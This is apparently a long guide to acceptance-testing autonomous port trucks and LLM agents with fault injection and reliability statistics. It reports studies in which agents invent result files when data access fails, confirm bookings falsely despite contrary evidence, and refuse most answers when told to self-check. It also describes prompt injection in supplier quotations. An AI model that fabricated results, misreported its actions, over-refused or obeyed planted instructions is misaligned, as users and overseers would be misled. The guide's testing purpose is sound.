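| Choose the next step | The model asks for the stock of brake discs | A reply from the model that is empty or cut off |
| Call a tool | The harness queries the stock database | A timeout, a refusal or a renamed field |
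| Read the reply | The harness adds the stock figure to the context | A wrong figure in the right format |
| Act | The agent orders 12 discs | A lost confirmation, or a confirmation of an order that doesn't exist |
| Report or hand over | The agent informs a person or another agent | A missing, incomplete or outdated message |

Testers can inject faults at these points without changing the agent. The tool in *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) injects faults at calls to the model, calls to tools, and messages that agents send and receive. The injector in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026) sits between the agent and its tools, and works with any agent that uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. This suits a buyer such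 as the port, which owns the stock database and can falsify its replies without the vendor's source code.

The faults fall into four groups. An open error is explicit, like a timeout or a refusal. A silent error looks like a normal reply, such as a plausible wrong value or a "success" message when nothing has changed. Messages between agents can arrive incomplete or not at all. An outsider can hide hostile instructions in a document that the agent reads.

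Iannillo and colleagues analysed 57,240 discussion threads about open-source tool servers to find out how common different tool faults are. Of the nearly 14,000 failures they used, 71% were open errors, 19% were wrong or malformed content, and 10% were late or missing replies. Silent errors are probably more common than these figures suggest, since people can only report faults they notice.

### Open errors

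Agents handle many open errors well. In *ReliabilityBench*, Gupta (2025) tested two models that are now old, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, in 1,280 runs of short tasks such as booking a meeting or the cheapest flight. In one part of the experiment, each type of fault had 80 runs. The agents completed 79 with timeouts, 78 with incomplete replies, 77 with a mixture of faults, and 75 with rate limits, where a service refuses because it has received too many requests. A gap of two to four runs is too small to support Gupta's conclusion that rate limits do the most harm. Paraphrases, distracting details and mid-task corrections had a larger effect, lowering success from 96.9% to 88.1%, so the port should vary its requests as well as its faults.

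An agent should repeat a call after a dropped connection, correct the call if the error identifies a wrong value, and stop and tell the user if it has no permission. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) tested 13 open models, ranging in size from 3 to 70 billion parameters, and found that the models' choice of response can depend on how the harness presents the error.

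In one comparison, the harness used two methods to add the same note to the conversation, repeating the error and advising the model to stop. Llama-3.3-70B stopped in only 2% of cases when the harness deleted the failed call and attached the note to an earlier message, but in all cases when the harness kept the failed call and put the note in a new message. The method made little difference for most of the other models.

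Woo and colleagues also gave a coding agent six small tasks that required fetching data and writing a result file. They ran each task with two models while the data service refused access. Without the note, the agent reported the problem in 7 of 12 runs and wrote a result file in 5, so it must have invented the contents. With the note in a new message, it reported the problem in all 12 runs and wrote no file. The port should therefore list both the harness version and the model version in its contract, because a change to either can affect how the agent handles errors.

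### Actions without a confirmation

Repeating a failed query is usually harmless, but repeating an order may not be. Suppose the agent orders 12 brake discs, the supplier's computer records the order, and the connection breaks before the confirmation arrives. If the agent repeats the order, the port may receive 24 discs. But if the order never reached the supplier and the agent assumes it did, the port receives none.

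Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, tested a harness with three main safeguards against this:

1. It records each action in a permanent log before sending it.
2. It gives the action a fixed identifier, and the receiving system ignores a second request with the same identifier.
3. After a crash, it asks the receiving system whether the action took effect.

Xu ran 7,513 trials each on Windows and Linux. In 200 trials on each system, the harness crashed after an action or received the same request twice. Simpler harnesses repeated the action in 117 of the 200, while the full harness never did. With only the third safeguard removed, the harness still never repeated an action, but in all 100 trials with a crash after the action, it couldn't determine whether the action had taken place. The port would receive the right number of discs, but its staff might reorder them by hand because the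 harness couldn't confirm the order.

The type of action also mattered. In a later set of trials where the reply was lost or late, the simpler harnesses always duplicated new alerts and ticket updates. They never duplicated status changes, because the receiving system rejected a change it had already made. A buyer should therefore test actions that add something each time, such as orders and payments, and count them in the supplier's system or a dummy copy of it.

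With its safeguards, the full harness handled about a seventh as many actions per second as the simplest one. It also left 75 of 100 actions unresolved, instead of declaring them complete, when Xu injected faults into its evidence storage. The trials replayed 96 recorded model replies, so they test the harness and not the model's judgement. They also reused 24 cases, so the thousands of trials provide less information than the same number of distinct cases would.

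### Silent errors

*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) compared open and silent errors. Six smaller or older models from the Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen families attempted 24 multi-step tasks in 1,920 trials, with at most one fault per trial. The open errors were a timeout, a missing tool and a renamed parameter. For the silent error, the injector changed the content of a reply but kept its format, for example by raising or lowering a number by 20% to 60%.

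The agents treated the reply as a problem in 91.3% of trials with an open error, 58.8% of trials with a silent error, and 26.8% of trials in which the call had succeeded. The figure for silent errors therefore includes some false alarms. If agents would have raised false alarms at the same rate in the silent-error trials, the wrong value itself prompted a reaction in only about 44% of the trials without a false alarm.

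Silent errors hardly changed the final state of the files and bookings, because an agent that reads a wrong figure may repeat it in its answer without acting on it. If the port's tester checks only which orders the agent placed, the tester will miss a false stock figure in the agent's report to a manager. As with the trucks, the port also needs several fault-free runs for comparison, because two such runs of the same task with the same model ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time.

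An obvious remedy is to instruct the agent to check every result. Kraishan tried this with two models, and it made no measurable difference.

*Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) reports tests of 14 models with corrupted replies from a web search, a second language model and a program that runs code. On average, the agents adopted more than a third of the corrupted replies from each tool, and 68.0% of those from the web search. Sometimes a model's written reasoning contained doubts about a reply, or even the correct answer, but the model still gave the user the false one, rarely with a warning. The port should therefore judge the agent by what it tells the user and what it does, and not count a doubt in its reasoning as a success.

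In *ToolRobustBench* (2026), all seven models did worst when tool output was corrupted. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 100% of the tasks in this group without corruption, 66% with light corruption and 42% with heavy corruption. With heavy changes to the tools' interfaces, it completed 93% of tasks.

The model's own replies can also arrive damaged. The AgentChaos project injected 65 variations of such faults into five agent systems, each tested with four models. Cutting a reply to 30% of its length reduced success more than server errors or timeouts did. A shortened reply can look complete, so it may not prompt the retry that usually follows a server error.

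Shortened replies were also the hardest to diagnose, with only 4.3% of cases diagnosed correctly. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) reports similar difficulty with other faults. The best model tested was given the logs of a run and ten possible faults, and it named the right one 24.8% of the time, compared with about 10% for guessing. The port should therefore keep the injector's own log, because neither side may be able to work out why a run failed.

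### Did the agent ignore the evidence?

*SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) shows that agents that act on false information often never received the evidence contradicting it. A buyer who complains that an agent ignored the evidence may therefore be mistaken.

In their airline example, a customer asks for a different flight. The agent requests the change and the booking tool reports success, but the tester has suppressed the change, so the reservation still contains the old flight. The agent can discover this by reading the reservation again. He and colleagues compare two possible runs:

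| | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| First | The tool reports success | The tool reports success |
| Then | The agent tells the customer that the flight has changed | The agent reads the reservation, which shows the old flight |
| Finally | The agent reads the reservation, which shows the old flight | The agent tells the customer that the flight has changed |

Both customers receive the same false message. In both runs the agent has adopted the fault, meaning that it has used the injected falsehood as if it were true. But only in run B did the agent have contrary evidence when it did so. "Ignored the evidence" therefore requires two things: the agent adopted the fault, and

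*t*<sub>evidence</sub> < *t*<sub>use</sub>

where *t*<sub>evidence</sub> is the moment when sufficient contrary evidence enters the agent's context and *t*<sub>use</sub> is the moment when the agent first uses the disputed fact. The evidence has to come from a source at least as authoritative as the false reply. It also has to concern the same reservation and the same request, and the injected fault must not have altered it.

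He and colleagues built 120 cases with four types of fault. They included a case only after showing that an agent could find the truth with its normal tools before using the falsehood. They ran five models: DeepSeek's Flash and V4 Pro, GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. A model faced a fault only in tasks that it had solved without one. In total there were 1,191 runs with faults, and the main analysis of suppressed booking changes covers 141 of them. The counts in the middle column below follow from the shares reported for each model:

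| When contrary evidence reached the agent | Runs | Runs that adopted the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Before first use | 57 | 17 |
| After first use | 27 | 27 |
| Never | 57 | 57 |
| Total | 141 | 101 |

The agents believed the tool's false report in 72% of all runs. They believed it in only 30% of the runs in which they had seen the contrary evidence in time, and in all 84 of the other runs.

GPT-5.6 Luna read the reservation in time in all 29 of its runs and adopted the fault in one. DeepSeek V4 Pro never read it again in 30 runs and adopted the fault in all of them. GPT-5.6 Terra also adopted the fault in all 25 of its runs, but had seen the evidence beforehand in only two.

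DeepSeek V4 Pro confirmed 30 changes without checking any of them, although it could have. A buyer can fault it for that, but not for ignoring contrary evidence, because it never saw any. For the same reason, the vendor can't use these runs to claim that its agent corrects itself when it sees such evidence. An acceptance report should therefore give the overall adoption rate, the number of runs in which contrary evidence arrived in time, and the adoption rate in those runs.

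The distinction also affects the repair. If the agent doesn't check the reservation, the vendor can make the harness read it before the agent replies to the customer. If the agent sees the old flight there and still tells the customer they're booked on the new one, an extra check won't help unless the harness also blocks the false message.

A small detail of the interface can determine whether an agent checks. He and colleagues repeated 115 runs with four of the models after removing a cue to read the reservation back:

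| | With the cue | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Read the reservation again | 61 of 115 | 18 of 115 |
| Saw contrary evidence before first use | 54 of 115 | 0 of 115 |
| Adopted the fault | 76 of 115 | 115 of 115 |

The models and the fault were the same, so an adoption rate reflects the interface as well as the model. The port should test the agent with the interface port staff will use, because a vendor's demonstration version might contain a helpful cue that theirs lacks.

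One of the four faults moved the date of a return flight to before the outbound flight. Both dates appeared in the same reply, so the agents could have noticed the error, but they used the impossible date in all 149 runs.

Of the 27 agents that saw the evidence late, 26 no longer maintained the falsehood at the end of the run, but by then a customer might have cancelled a hotel booking. Of the 17 that saw the evidence in time and adopted the falsehood anyway, 14 still maintained it at the end. The port should record separately whether the agent prevented the error, corrected itself later, or repaired the consequences.

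Automated graders often misjudge whether an agent adopted a fault and where it first used the false information. One grader marked 16 of 20 runs as adoptions although the agent had resisted the fault. The best grader at locating the first use found the exact step in only 51% of cases. A person should therefore read the logs of any run that could decide the sale.

### Messages between agents

Some products divide work among several agents. One might plan an order, another collect prices, a third check them and a fourth decide. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) disturbed the messages between such agents in a study of more than 29,000 runs, covering 100 tasks and three models: DeepSeek V4 Flash and two Qwen models with 9 and 27 billion parameters. Messages were lost, delayed, incomplete or altered, or they repeated old content.

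The injected fault reached its target in 15,882 runs, and 80.2% of these failed. Among the failures with complete records, 20.7% were silent, meaning that the agents carried on without any immediate sign of trouble. When part of a message was missing, 76.2% of these failures were silent, because the rest of the message was still readable.

Some of these runs count as failures only under a strict definition. In one example, the checking agent accepted a message that lacked three required pieces of evidence. The final answer was correct, but the run counted as a failure because the evidence was incomplete. A port that needs an audit trail for its orders would want this strict definition, while another buyer might care only about the answer.

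The arrangement of the agents greatly affected how many tasks they completed. With faults injected, agents in a chain completed 3.3% of tasks, and agents under a supervisor completed 3.2%. Agents completed 53.0% in a third arrangement, which added a second route that sent the evidence directly to the deciding agent. Adding this route prevented far more failures than changing the model did.

The comparison is biased towards the second route, though, because most of the faults hit the one message it duplicated and left the duplicate intact. For faults at earlier points, the arrangements differed by less than 0.7 percentage points. The second route doesn't help if the same fault affects both sources. The port should therefore corrupt a price once before the two routes divide and once on a single route.

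### Hostile instructions in documents

In an attack called prompt injection, a supplier's quotation could contain hidden text telling the port's agent to order from that supplier regardless of price. The model receives the quotation and the port's instructions in the same context, so it may treat the hidden text as an instruction.

A buyer should test the agent by planting instructions in every channel through which outsiders can send it text, including emails, attachments, web pages and tool replies. The instructions can be harmless, such as telling the agent to order a fictitious part in a dummy system. The test report should give the share of runs in which the agent obeyed the planted instruction and the share in which it still completed its real task. Without the second figure, an agent that refuses to read any document would get a perfect score.

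*AgentCheck* (2026) provides a recent measurement, from July 2026. It tested five agent configurations, mostly with smaller or older models such as GPT-4.1 mini, on 12 types of fault with ten runs each. Adding up its results gives these totals:

| Group of faults | Runs passed |
|---|---|
| Tool execution | 184 of 200 |
| Data quality | 95 of 200 |
| Security | 184 of 200 |

The agents did much better with security faults than with bad data, but 11 of the 16 security failures came from one of the four types, so the port should ask for results by type of attack. An attacker can also keep trying, and if each attempt had an independent 8% chance of success, matching the overall failure rate here, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts would be about 57%.

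### Do larger and newer models cope better?

Iannillo and colleagues tested whether larger models handle faults better. They compared two open models from the same family, gpt-oss with 20 and 120 billion parameters, in three harnesses. Each combination attempted 25 tasks three times in each of three conditions (without the injector, with it idle and with it active), for a total of 1,350 runs. With faults, the average task score fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. The larger model finished 91.1% of the faulted runs and the smaller one 95.6%, and the larger model kept no greater share of its fault-free score than the smaller one did.

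This is weak evidence against a benefit from size. Both models did about equally well without faults, so the tasks hardly measured any extra ability the larger model may have, and the statistical uncertainty allows for a modest difference either way. Most of the injected faults were permanent, so some tasks may have become impossible. An agent that honestly reports that a database is down could then get a low score for completing the task. By contrast, one agent converted units from memory without using its tools and scored 9.8 out of 10 for fulfilling the task. The port should check where an answer came from as well as whether it looks right.

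The figures in AgentChaos only partly support its stronger claim that an agent system's design determines its robustness and that systems rank the same with all four models. MapCoder, which passes work along a fixed chain, lost 46 to 49 percentage points on a programming test with every model, far more than the other systems. But a system whose agents debate each other lost the second most with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the least with GPT-5.2.

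Newer models still have trouble with silent errors. In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026), three GPT-5.6 models had to report counts based on tool replies, some of which were silently wrong. The models gave wrong counts in 59.0% to 89.4% of the runs with faults. Sol had the highest rate, although it was the most accurate of the three in runs without faults.

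When the researchers told the models to run a check themselves, wrong answers fell to 4.5%. But accuracy on tests without faults also fell, from 92.1% to 20.4%, apparently because the models mostly refused to answer. A buyer who ran only the tests with faults would have mistaken this for a success. The refusals weren't necessary for safety, since the best of the six set-ups kept wrong answers to at most 1.4% and accuracy without faults above 95%.

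Advice on how to recover from a fault may help an older model but not a newer one. In *AgentFaultBench* (2026), such advice raised GPT-4o mini's successes from 24 to 34 out of 48. Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded in 36 of 48 with or without it. These results come from only three related tasks, so they can't show how often Claude Opus 5.5 would recover in general.

More capable agents can be more vulnerable to some faults. *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most* (2026) reports this in a study of five OpenAI models, from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6 Astra. An error message might recommend a command that makes sense for a programmer but not for the agent, and a more capable agent may be better at carrying it out. The port can test for this with little effort by collecting the real error messages of its stock database and returning each one to the agent once.

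The strongest models on sale in December 2026 are newer than any in these studies, so their failure rates could be different, and perhaps much lower. A port that buys an agent built on one of them has to measure those rates itself, starting with false stock figures and false confirmations.

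## Setting the pass mark and the number of trials

The port has to decide what counts as a failure before it can measure how often a truck or an agent fails. A collision or a wrong order clearly counts, but it is harder to classify a truck that slows to walking pace or an agent that won't order anything until a person has checked the stock.

### Four outcomes

Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues (2021), in *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems*, reviewed the terms engineers use for a system's behaviour under a fault. Many papers left the terms undefined or used them in conflicting ways. The definitions they propose depend on whether the system stays safe, whether it still does its job, and whether it does the job as well as it would without the fault. For a truck with a covered lens, the outcomes could look like this:

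| Outcome | What the truck does | Term in the taxonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Carries on correctly | Delivers its container at normal speed, using its other sensors | Fail-operational |
| Degrades and says so | Slows to 8 km/h, alerts the control room and delivers late | Fail-degraded |
| Falls back safely | Stops outside the crane lanes and raises an alarm | Fail-safe |
| Fails | Hits the trailer or stops in front of a moving crane | Fail-unsafe |

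The taxonomy doesn't require a system to signal that it is degraded, but the port should require this. Otherwise a truck could work with a dirty lens for weeks, and the port would find out only when a second sensor failed. The port may also count harmless breaches of the contract, such as a safe stop with no alarm, as failures.

Each term applies only to a particular combination of faults. A truck may be fail-safe when its left front camera is covered but fail-unsafe when its laser scanner data also arrives late. A vendor who calls a truck "fail-safe" should therefore say for which faults.

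Whether a stop is safe also depends on the surroundings. Stolte and colleagues note that when an automated vehicle pulls over after a fault, other road users may have to adapt. Annex B of the port's contract, which marks the crane lanes, should therefore also mark other places where a stopped truck would endanger someone or block a fire engine.

### Why "no collision" is a poor pass mark

A truck that stops at every disturbance will never hit the trailer, so it passes any test that counts only collisions, even though it may stop too often on a wet night to be useful.

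Faults can have large effects that don't show up in collision counts, even when vehicles keep moving. In *Fault-Tolerant MARL for CAVs under Observation Perturbations for Highway On-Ramp Merging* (2025), simulated cars received false positions and speeds for their neighbours while merging. In one comparison the collision rate barely changed, but the cars took significantly longer to finish. The paper notes that faults which delay traffic can even improve the safety figures.

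The San Francisco power cut had similar effects on real streets. Waymo (2026) told California's utilities regulator that 829 of its cars were in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. The cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer, and eventually drove on by themselves after over 96% of these stops. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. One ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes, and stopped cars blocked firefighters responding to two fires. Neither account mentions a collision.

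The port therefore needs several measures. The table compares two imaginary trucks, each with 59 covered-lens runs and 1,000 hours of ordinary work:

| Measure | Truck A | Truck B |
|---|---|---|
| Safety: runs with contact | 0 | 0 |
| Work: containers delivered no more than a minute late | 0 of 59 | 52 of 59 |
| Detection: typical time until the alarm | 0.4 s | 1.1 s |
| False alarms in 1,000 hours without a fault | 120 | 4 |
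| Recovery: runs in which the truck resumed work within 30 s of the lens clearing | 6 of 59 | 57 of 59 |

Truck A detects the fault sooner, but truck B is clearly the better purchase. A test that recorded only contact would rate them equally.

The safety measure should include how close the truck came to the trailer, because a shrinking distance is a warning sign even when there are no collisions. One type of random injection by Jha and colleagues caused no hazards but still brought the car closer to other road users.

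False alarms need their own limit because a vendor can reduce missed faults by allowing more false alarms. *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems* (Sparrow, Tate and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a radar that reports moving targets, where raising the threshold reduces false alarms but makes the radar miss more real targets. Suppose a lens gets blocked once per 1,000 hours and the truck raises a false alarm once per 100 hours. Even if it detects every blocked lens, ten of every eleven alarms are false, and control room staff will soon stop taking them seriously.

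Software agents can also recover from faults, but doing so takes extra tool calls. Gupta compared two agent designs under injected tool faults. The simpler one recovered from 38 of 47 faults, with an average of 1.2 extra calls per fault. The other, which reflects on its mistakes before retrying, recovered from 35 of 52, with an average of 1.8 extra calls. The samples are too small to show which design is better, but a buyer who pays per call would want to know both the recovery rate and the number of extra calls.

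### Matched runs

Truck B delivered 52 of 59 containers on time with a lens covered, but the port can't judge the fault's effect until it knows how many the truck delivers on time with clean lenses. If it delivers 53 of 59, the fault made almost no difference. The port needs matched runs, which repeat the same route, load and traffic with and without the fault.

In a simulator, testers can match runs exactly by reusing the random seed, the number from which the program generates all its random choices. *Attacks and Faults Injection in Self-Driving Agents on the Carla Simulator* (2022) describes runs with the same vehicles and pedestrians in the same positions each time. A run succeeded only if the car reached its destination within a time limit, so a car that stayed put would fail.

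*Intersection focused Situation Coverage-based Verification and Validation Framework for Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) proposes running 100 drives without added faults, repeating them with faults, and attributing the extra crashes to the faults. But comparing only the totals can hide part of the effect. If 10 drives end in a crash without the fault and 14 with it, the fault may have caused four new crashes, or it may have caused nine and prevented five by slowing the car. The port can tell which happened only by comparing each drive with its repeat.

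On a track, the port can do the runs with and without the fault in random order, so that changes in the light and the brakes affect both groups equally.

*BT-Agent* (Hübel, Lilja and colleagues, 2026) used matched conditions to test robots directed by a language model. It kept the tasks, completion rules and agent settings the same and changed only the faults, some of which falsely reported that the robot had finished an action. Some of the tasks are impossible, such as finding a kayak that isn't there, and the correct result is a report that the robot can't find it. The port needs a similar rule for faults that make a task impossible, so that an agent passes if it reports that the stock database is down and orders nothing.

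### Who judges an unclear run?

If the truck brakes hard while its lens is covered and nothing is in its way, it may have avoided a worker who was about to step out, or it may have braked for nothing. We can't tell which from the fact that nobody got hurt.

Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, describe a procedure for assessing safety monitors that either let a vehicle continue or intervene. The assessor writes down beforehand when an intervention is necessary, without using the monitor's own score. If the monitor let the vehicle continue, the assessor checks the recording for what happened next. If it intervened, the assessor has to reconstruct what would have happened otherwise, usually in a simulator, and the result depends on the simulator's assumptions, such as whether a worker would have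 stepped back.

A program can judge clear cases, such as whether the supplier's records contain exactly 12 brake discs, but people need to judge the unclear ones. Waymo told the regulator that without an expert's review of each stop, nobody can always be certain that a car needed the help it received. For the port, two reviewers could watch the recordings separately without knowing whether the tester had injected a fault. The contract should name a third person to decide when they disagree.

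The test plan should also specify how to count runs that remain unclear, because a vendor has a strong reason to argue over each one. If 56 of 59 runs pass and three are disputed, the data support a failure rate of at most 5% if all three count as passes, but the limit rises to about 13% if they count as failures.

### What a clean series proves

Let *p* be the true probability that the truck fails when a given fault strikes. It gets through one run with probability 1 − *p*, and through *n* independent runs with probability

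(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If *p* is large, a clean series is unlikely. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which a clean series would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup>

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, so the limit is roughly 3/*n*. Engineers call a plan that allows no failures a zero-failure test.

| Clean runs | 95% upper limit on the failure rate | Chance that a truck with a 2% failure rate passes |
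|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 67% |
| 59 | 5.0% | 30% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 0.2% |

The documentation for the statistics package `reliability` gives 2,995 as the number of clean trials needed for a limit of 0.1%. Running them would take months with a truck but might take an afternoon with a software agent, because the port can run many copies at once.

The "95%" means that if the true failure rate is above the limit, a series with this few failures occurs less than 5% of the time. It doesn't mean the truck has a 95% chance of being below the limit, because that chance also depends on how good the truck was likely to be, given what was known before the test.

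Only runs in which the fault was active count towards *n*. When the claim is that an agent heeds contrary evidence, a run counts only if the evidence arrived in time, as in SSCBench.

### Buyer's risk and vendor's risk

A truck that fails 2% of the time passes all 59 runs about 30% of the time. If the port needs a failure rate below 1%, that is a high chance of accepting a bad truck. If the port only needs a rate below 5%, the truck is good enough, and the test wrongly rejects it about 70% of the time.

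Truett (2013), in *Using Operating Characteristic (OC) Curves to Balance Cost and Risk*, a guide for US military testers, recommends choosing a failure rate that the buyer wants to reject and a lower one that it wants to accept. The buyer's risk is the chance of accepting a product at the bad rate, and the vendor's risk is the chance of the buyer rejecting one at the good rate. The table uses 5% as the bad rate and gives the vendor's risk for a truck that fails 1% of the time and for one that fails 2%.

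| Plan | Buyer's risk (5% truck) | Vendor's risk (1% truck) | Vendor's risk (2% truck) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 runs, no failures allowed | 4.8% | 45% | 70% |
| 93 runs, up to 1 failure | 5.0% | 24% | 56% |
| 124 runs, up to 2 failures | 5.0% | 13% | 45% |
| 181 runs, up to 4 failures | 4.9% | 4% | 30% |

All four plans protect the port about equally. The extra runs in the longer plans mainly protect the vendor, so a vendor confident in its truck has a good reason to pay for them.

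Allowing some failures makes a test less likely to reject good products. To have a 95% chance of completing 59 runs without a failure, a truck would have to fail less than once in 1,150 runs, even though the port would accept one failure in 20. Minitab's *Example of Demonstration Test Plan* describes a similar problem with a test of product lifetime, in which a product that lasted four times as long as required would pass only about 61% of the time.

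Truett's examples show what happens when a buyer sets only one rate. Suppose the requirement is at most 10% failures, the budget is 50 runs and the buyer's risk may not exceed 10%. The plan can then allow only one failure, and a product that fails just 5% of the time has a 28% chance of passing. If the buyer instead mainly wants to reject products that fail 20% of the time, the plan can allow six failures in 50 runs. The buyer's risk is still about 10%, and a product that exactly meets the 10% requirement has a 77% chance of passing.

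Whether any failure is tolerable depends on its kind. The port might allow two late alarms in 124 runs but no contact with the dummy worker, in which case it should set a separate limit for each. Even 124 runs without contact would support only the claim that the contact rate is at most 2.4%.

### From runs to failures per hour

A failure rate under a fault matters more if the fault is common. To estimate how often the truck will fail in service, the port multiplies the two:

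failures per hour = faults per hour × probability of failure per fault

If a lens gets blocked once per 1,000 hours and the truck fails in at most 5% of those cases, this fault causes at most 5 failures per 100,000 hours. Thirty trucks that each work 6,000 hours a year would have up to nine such failures a year. That may be acceptable for late alarms but isn't for collisions. With 299 clean runs instead of 59, the limit falls to about two a year.

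The failures may not be spread evenly over the year. Sparrow and colleagues warn that machines with the same design and training are likely to fail in the same way, possibly at the same time. If freezing fog makes one truck's software fail, all 30 trucks may fail on the same night.

The port also has to test more than one fault. Testing 20 types of fault at 59 runs each requires 1,180 runs. On Yuan and Kurdahi's test bench, at 12 minutes per run, these would take 236 hours, or almost ten days around the clock. On a track, at ten minutes per run, they would take about 25 working days.

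Such a plan is risky for a vendor. A truck that fails 1% of the time under each fault has about one chance in 140,000 of completing all 1,180 runs without a failure. Even a truck that fails 0.1% of the time has only a 31% chance. If the plan instead allows up to four failures in 181 runs for each fault, a truck with a 1% failure rate passes all 20 tests about half the time, but the port needs 3,620 runs.

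If a truck passes all 1,180 runs, adding up the separate limits for each fault overstates its plausible failure rate. If each of the 20 faults occurs once per 1,000 hours, the limits add up to 100 failures per 100,000 hours. But a truck close to the 5% limit for every fault would almost certainly have failed at least one run. Treating the 1,180 runs as one series gives a limit of about 0.25% on the average chance of failure per fault, or about 5 failures per 100,000 hours in total.

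The port can also vary the number of runs by fault. If a fault occurs once in 100,000 hours and the truck completes 20 runs with that fault without failing, the fault causes at most 0.14 failures in that time. The port could use the time saved to run more trials of common faults, or of rare ones that could kill someone.

### What breaks the sums

Runs that aren't independent provide less evidence. Suppose the port does its 59 runs on six afternoons, and the light matters so much that all the runs on one afternoon end the same way. It then has only six independent results, and the upper limit is 39% instead of 5%. Real runs usually lie somewhere between these extremes. If the software is deterministic, repeating a simulated drive with the same seed adds nothing, because the result will be the same each time.

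In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2022) list several reasons why failures cluster. A system may stay for a while in the conditions that cause it to fail, its surroundings may become steadily more demanding, or one failure may corrupt its memory and lead to the next. The port can reduce these effects by restarting the truck between runs and spreading the runs over different days, parts of the yard and drivers of other vehicles.

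When an assessor doubts that runs are independent, a longer clean record can reduce confidence. In one of Salako and Muhammad's examples, confidence rises at first and then falls towards zero as clean runs accumulate. This can happen because an unreliable system would also produce a long clean record if it ran in easy conditions throughout. Their calculation takes the most pessimistic view that the evidence allows, so the result is a warning and not a reason for a port to stop testing early.

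The formula is valid only for runs drawn from the conditions the claim covers, so runs whose faults were chosen by guided search don't count towards *n*, even if they are all clean.

Sparrow and colleagues object more broadly that statistical sampling won't work for autonomous systems at all, because nobody knows how often each combination of surroundings, mission and internal state will occur. This is a serious problem for a claim such as "the truck is safe in our port". The port can instead make a narrower claim, such as "with one front camera covered, at 15 km/h, on the routes and in the weather listed in Annex D", and draw each run at random from that list. The limit then applies to the average over the list, so the truck may still fail every time in one rare situation.

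**Unknown fault frequencies.** If the port's logs contain three blocked lenses in 3,000 hours, the best estimate is one per 1,000 hours, but with so few events the 95% upper limit is about 2.6. Multiplying that upper limit by the 5% limit gives 13 failures per 100,000 hours instead of 5. The logs may also omit dirt that nobody noticed.

Allowing retests makes a bad truck more likely to pass. A truck that fails 5% of the time has a 4.8% chance of passing 59 runs in a row. If the vendor may try five times without improving the truck, its chance of passing at least once rises to 22%. The port's sample contract allows one correction and a second series. If the correction does nothing, the truck has about a 9.5% chance of passing. The port can bring this back to 5% by requiring 72 clean runs in each series.

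Adding runs to a failed series until the average looks good enough causes the same problem. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025) warn in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* that extending a fixed-length test this way invalidates its statistical guarantee. A vendor could also train its truck specifically for the test, and no choice of *n* protects the port against that.

### Stopping early without cheating

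A zero-failure test can end at the first failure, because the verdict can no longer change. For a truck that fails 5% of the time, the test will last only about 19 runs on average.

Sequential tests extend this idea to plans that allow failures. The tester checks the results after every run and stops when a rule fixed in advance says so. The statistician Abraham Wald developed the classic version in the 1940s. It compares how well two failure rates explain the results so far. With 1% as the good rate, 5% as the bad rate and both risks at about 5%, the rule is:

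| Failures so far | Accept the truck after | Reject the truck if they occur within |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72 runs | – |
| 1 | 112 runs | – |
| 2 | 152 runs | the first 8 runs |
| 3 | 192 runs | the first 48 runs |
| 4 | 232 runs | the first 88 runs |

Each failure adds 40 runs to the number the vendor needs to pass. A truck that fails 1% of the time needs about 110 runs on average, compared with 181 under the fixed plan with similar risks. A truck whose failure rate is between the two rates may need many more, so the contract should set a maximum number of runs and specify what happens if the truck reaches it.

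Recent robotics research confirms that such savings are realistic, although most of it compares two robots instead of testing one against a fixed limit. Snyder and colleagues' method needed up to 32% fewer trials than earlier sequential methods. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) reports savings of 25% to 35% over fixed-length tests, and more when testers gave partial credit for incomplete tasks. For the port, this might mean recording how far from the trailer the truck stopped. *AnyRank* (2026) extends the approach to ranking several robots and repeats that the method must correct for early stopping to avoid too many false positives.

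Snyder and colleagues' method also assumes that the runs are independent and that conditions don't change during the test. If the vendor updates the truck's software partway through, the runs after the update therefore count as a new test.

### Using earlier evidence

By the time a buyer considers a truck model, the vendor has usually tested it on a bench, and other ports may have used it for years. That history is good evidence and worth using.

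Bayesian statistics combines earlier evidence with new results. The assessor assigns a starting probability to every possible failure rate and updates these probabilities after the test. But as *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) notes, the conclusion depends heavily on the starting probabilities when a test produces few or no failures. A vendor could therefore choose optimistic starting probabilities and need hardly any runs.

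Conservative Bayesian inference asks for much less. The assessor states only what the evidence can support and then assumes the worst about everything else. Suppose the vendor's bench results make the port 80% confident that the failure rate is at most 0.1%. In the worst case, there is an 80% chance that the rate is exactly 0.1% and a 20% chance that it is just above the 5% limit. After *n* clean runs, the port's confidence that the rate is at most 5% is

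*θ*(1 − *ε*)<sup>*n*</sup> / [*θ*(1 − *ε*)<sup>*n*</sup> + (1 − *θ*)(1 − *b*)<sup>*n*</sup>]

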